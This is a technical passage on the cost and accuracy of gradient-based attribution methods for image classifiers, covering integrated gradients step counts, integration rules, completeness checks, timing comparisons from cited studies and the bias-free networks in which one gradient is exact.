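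Batching saves time but uses more memory. The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, so the graphics card must store them for every image in the batch. If one photograph's activations take 0.1 GB, a batch of 50 takes 5 GB. A user with less memory can split the steps into smaller batches and add up the results, which gives the same map apart from rounding. TensorFlow's integrated gradients tutorial processes 32 steps at a time by default.

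Time and memory matter most when a map is part of training. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, measured the time and memory needed to train a ResNet-50 with a penalty on its attribution maps. Such a penalty can discourage the network from relying on unwanted features. With two photographs per training step, expected gradients with 32 references took 1.12 seconds and 14.57 GB, compared with 0.0086 seconds and 4.21 GB for a method that needs one gradient.

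Expected gradients thus used 3.5 times as much memory and 130 times as much time. The number of gradients explains only a 32-fold increase in time, and Hesse and colleagues do not explain the rest. These figures are for training, which has to differentiate through the map, so they don't carry over directly to computing maps for a finished classifier.

### How many steps are enough

A computer cannot evaluate the integral in integrated gradients exactly for most networks, so it adds up a finite number of gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues use $m$ evenly spaced points and take the gradient at the far end of each interval:

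$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial z_c\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

For the example function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$ with a reference of 0, the points for five steps are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so the score is $2 \times 2/5 = 0.8$, compared with a true score of 1. With 50 steps, 24 points are below 1 and one is exactly at the corner, where software usually sets the slope to 0, so the score is $2 \times 24/50 = 0.96$.

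With one step, the formula uses only the gradient at the photograph. If the reference is zero, this equals gradient times input, and the score is 0.

Other integration rules place or weight the points differently. The trapezoidal rule, which TensorFlow's tutorial uses, averages the gradients at the two ends of each interval and needs just one extra gradient in total. The midpoint rule takes the gradient in the middle of each interval. They give these scores for the example:

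| Steps | Far end of each interval | Trapezoidal rule | Midpoint rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

The perfect scores are partly luck, because they depend on where the corner falls between the points. When the slope changes smoothly, doubling the number of steps cuts the trapezoidal rule's error to about a quarter. The slope of a ReLU network jumps, and a jump inside an interval limits the accuracy of all three rules. In this example, doubling the number of steps only halves their largest possible error.

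The trapezoidal rule still has an advantage for saturated classifiers. The gradient is often large near the reference and small at the photograph, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found for Inception V4. A sum that includes the photograph but leaves out the reference then tends to be too low. With evenly spaced points, most of the gradients are also computed where the classifier's output changes little, so placing the points more densely near the reference should give the same accuracy with fewer gradients.

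Random points are less efficient, which is one reason expected gradients needs more passes than integrated gradients for the same accuracy. If expected gradients always uses the reference 0 in the example, each draw contributes either 2 or 0, with equal probability. The average of 50 draws has a standard error of 0.14, and reducing that to 0.04 takes 625 draws.

### Completeness as a check

Checking completeness shows whether there are enough steps and takes only two forward passes, one for the logit at the photograph and one for the logit at the reference. In the example, the 50-step score of 0.96 leaves a gap of 4%. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the gap within 5%, and the example function needs at least 21 steps to do so.

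The numbers that people use in practice vary widely:

| Source | Classifier | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* | Inception V4 | 500 |
| TensorFlow's tutorial, photograph of a fireboat | Inception V1 | 240 |
| TensorFlow's tutorial, photograph of a panda | Inception V1 | 55 |
| Hesse and colleagues | AlexNet | 128 |

TensorFlow's integrated gradients tutorial uses 50 steps by default but says an accurate result can take thousands. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network they describe as highly nonlinear. A fixed default is therefore risky, even across different photographs with the same classifier.

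Whether a gap is large is partly a matter of judgement. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests comparing it with the size of the output. Expressing the gap as a percentage of the difference between the two logits tells the reader little when that difference is close to zero, as it can be with a lightly blurred reference.

A small gap also does not guarantee accurate scores, because errors in different pixels can cancel. Suppose a classifier's logit is $f(x_1) - f(x_2)$, both pixels are 2 and the reference is black. The logit is 0 for both the image and the reference, and the true scores are 1 and −1. A single step gives both pixels a score of 0, so the total is correct but both scores are wrong.

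Comparing whole maps avoids this problem. Hesse and colleagues compared the individual scores in maps computed with up to 256 steps with those in a 300-step map, and found that 128 steps were enough for AlexNet. But AlexNet has only eight layers, and the gradients of deeper networks can change more abruptly, so a ResNet-50 may need more steps. SmoothGrad has no known total to check against, but a user can compare the maps from two separate sets of noisy copies.

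### Measured times

Møller and colleagues timed their nine methods on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The times are in seconds:

| Method | ResNet50 | VGG16 | ConvNeXt | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM, after training | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| NEMt, after training | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Saliency | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
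| Grad-CAM++ | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.046 | 0.115 | 0.081 | 0.124 | 0.092 |
| IBA | 0.117 | 0.358 | 0.486 | – | 0.320 |
| Smooth Pixel Mask | 3.349 | 3.873 | 5.026 | 6.441 | 4.672 |
| RISE | 9.235 | 16.599 | 14.203 | 11.303 | 12.835 |

(The paper prints an average of 0.240 for IBA, which divides the sum of three times by four.)

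These figures make sense only as times per photograph, although Møller and colleagues describe them as the average time "to generate attributions for the full evaluation dataset", which could mean the total for all 1,000 photographs. If they were totals, saliency on ResNet50 would take seven millionths of a second per photograph, far too little for a forward and a backward pass.

Integrated gradients takes about 7 times as long as saliency on ResNet50 and 19 times as long on VGG16. Møller and colleagues do not state how many steps they used, and the number cannot be worked out from these ratios, because computing 50 gradients in batches can take much less time than computing them one by one.

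*Learn to Rank* used the same type of card and averaged its times over 100 runs. Integrated gradients took 0.251 seconds on ViT-B/16, about twice as long as Møller and colleagues report for their vision transformer. Different step counts, batch sizes or versions of the transformer could explain the gap. The method took 0.157 seconds on ViT-B/32, which processes a quarter as many patches. Such timings can distinguish milliseconds from seconds, but a twofold difference between studies is weak evidence about the methods.

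Neither study timed SmoothGrad or LRP. SmoothGrad with 50 copies should take about as long as integrated gradients with 50 steps, since both compute 50 gradients. On ResNet50, 50 separate saliency maps would take $50 \times 0.007 = 0.35$ seconds, and batching should reduce this. LRP needs about as many passes as saliency, but Hesse and colleagues point out that its rules require custom code for each network component. This code may not run on a graphics card, so the pass count may underestimate LRP's running time.

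### Methods that need training first

Ra-NEM is faster than saliency because it needs no backward pass when it produces a map. It runs the classifier forward and then runs a smaller second network. But a user first has to train that second network for each classifier, which took Møller and colleagues from 700 seconds for ResNet50 to 980 seconds for VGG16.

Training Ra-NEM saves time overall only if it is then used for enough maps. On ResNet50, Ra-NEM takes 9.232 seconds less per map than RISE, so it makes up its training time after 76 maps. It needs about 16,000 maps to do so against integrated gradients, which takes only 0.046 seconds per map, and more than 100,000 against saliency. For a few hundred photographs, integrated gradients is much quicker overall than Ra-NEM.

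AHA, the trained method in *Learn to Rank*, takes about 4.5 hours to train on four cards for ViT-B/16 and then 0.016 seconds per map. The paper calculates that AHA's total time, including training, matches that of MDA (13.6 seconds per map) at 1,190 maps and that of TIS at 14,070. The same calculation gives about 69,000 maps for integrated gradients. These map counts are based on elapsed training time, so they are about four times as high for someone who pays for each card separately.

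Testing a map can take more computation than making it. A deletion curve with 224 steps takes about as much arithmetic as 112 gradients. Gevaert and colleagues also list a robustness test that recomputes the map for many slightly altered copies of the image. With 10 copies, this test would require 10 gradients for saliency and 500 for integrated gradients with 50 steps.

### When one pass is exact

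For some networks, integrated gradients needs only one gradient. Hesse and colleagues prove this for networks in which multiplying the image by a positive number multiplies the logit by the same number:

$$z_c(\alpha x) = \alpha\,z_c(x)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ gives

$$\alpha\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

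The factor $\alpha$ cancels, so the gradient is the same at every point on the line from zero to the photograph. The average slope equals the slope at the photograph, and integrated gradients with a zero reference equals gradient times input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, 0) = x_i\,\frac{\partial z_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A network has this property if it consists only of ReLUs, average or max pooling, and convolutions or other weighted sums without biases. A single bias is enough to break it. For example, the logit $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2)$ is 2 when both pixels are 1, and both methods give scores of 3 and −1. Adding a bias of −1 changes the logit to $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2 - 1)$, which is 1 for the same pixels. Gradient times input still gives 3 and −1, but integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 because the neuron is now inactive on the first half of the path.

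The result applies to logits but not to probabilities, because softmax outputs do not scale in proportion to their inputs. It also does not apply to standard vision transformers or ConvNeXt, because their activation functions and normalisation layers do not scale proportionally either. It requires a reference of zero, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge may not suit every task.

Removing the biases from a finished classifier would change its answers, so Hesse and colleagues trained new networks without them. They measured how often the correct class was among the network's five highest-scored classes on ImageNet. The last two columns show how far gradient times input differed from integrated gradients, as an average percentage:

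| Classifier | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The remaining differences in the last column come from approximating the integral. Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal, which is fair for VGG16, but on ResNet-50 the error rate rises by almost a fifth, from 7.44% to 8.88%. Their ResNet-50 is also a variant designed to work without normalisation layers. Standard ResNets use batch normalisation, which adds its own biases, so removing only the explicit ones would leave some biases in place.

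*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) gives a reason to be cautious about ignoring biases in an ordinary network. The output of a ReLU network is the sum of gradient times input and a contribution from the biases, which depends on the image because the image determines which neurons are active. On CIFAR-100, the bias contribution alone identified the correct class more than 30% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing among the 100 classes. The two findings are compatible because a network can store useful information in its biases when it has them, but has to learn another solution when trained without them.

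### Whether extra passes buy faithfulness

More steps bring an integrated gradients map closer to the exact map for the chosen reference, but they cannot correct a poor choice of reference. In the black ball example, the black and white references give opposite maps, and both are exact after a single step. More steps also cannot improve a deletion score once the order of the pixels has stopped changing.

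The comparison by Hesse and colleagues on ordinary AlexNet shows how much one gradient can achieve. Their tests replace pixels with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. The first two measures use the sign of the scores and record the logit, while the last two use absolute values and record accuracy:

| Method | Gradients | Keep positive pixels (higher is better) | Keep negative pixels (lower is better) | Keep top pixels (higher is better) | Remove top pixels (lower is better) |
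|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 14.12 | 14.10 |
| Saliency | 1 | 3.62 | 3.88 | 20.78 | 11.82 |
| Expected gradients | 1 | 4.92 | 2.97 | 20.49 | 13.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 128 | 7.57 | 1.67 | 25.22 | 11.12 |

When each method computes only one gradient, expected gradients does better on the two signed measures and saliency does better on the two absolute ones. Integrated gradients scores best on all four, but saliency, with its single gradient, achieves 60% of integrated gradients' improvement over a random pixel order when the test keeps the top pixels, and 77% when it removes them. Saliency's failure on the signed measures is unsurprising because the sign of a raw gradient is ambiguous.

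The table omits the most useful comparison, gradient times input on ordinary AlexNet. This method also requires only one gradient and, like integrated gradients with a zero reference, measures contributions relative to zero. Comparing their scores would show what the other 127 gradients in integrated gradients add. Hesse and colleagues report gradient times input only for the network without biases, where it matches integrated gradients almost exactly, as expected from their proof.

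In the 2026 studies, methods that took longer did not always score higher. Møller and colleagues found that integrated gradients, which takes longer than saliency, did almost no better on ResNet50 but much better on ConvNeXt and the transformer. In *Learn to Rank*, LeGrad took only 0.006 seconds on ViT-B/16 and scored higher than integrated gradients, which took about 40 times as long. On ViT-B/32, integrated gradients scored slightly higher. Across eight datasets, Gevaert and colleagues found that DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT's scores over several references and so takes more computation, did not always outperform DeepLIFT.

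These studies compare methods that differ in more than the amount of computation, so they cannot show how much an extra pass helps. A direct test would give SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and expected gradients 50 gradients each on the same photographs, then repeat the comparison with 10 and 200. Neither of the 2026 studies does this, and Hesse and colleagues leave out SmoothGrad and LRP. How those two methods compare with integrated gradients for the same amount of computation is therefore still unknown.
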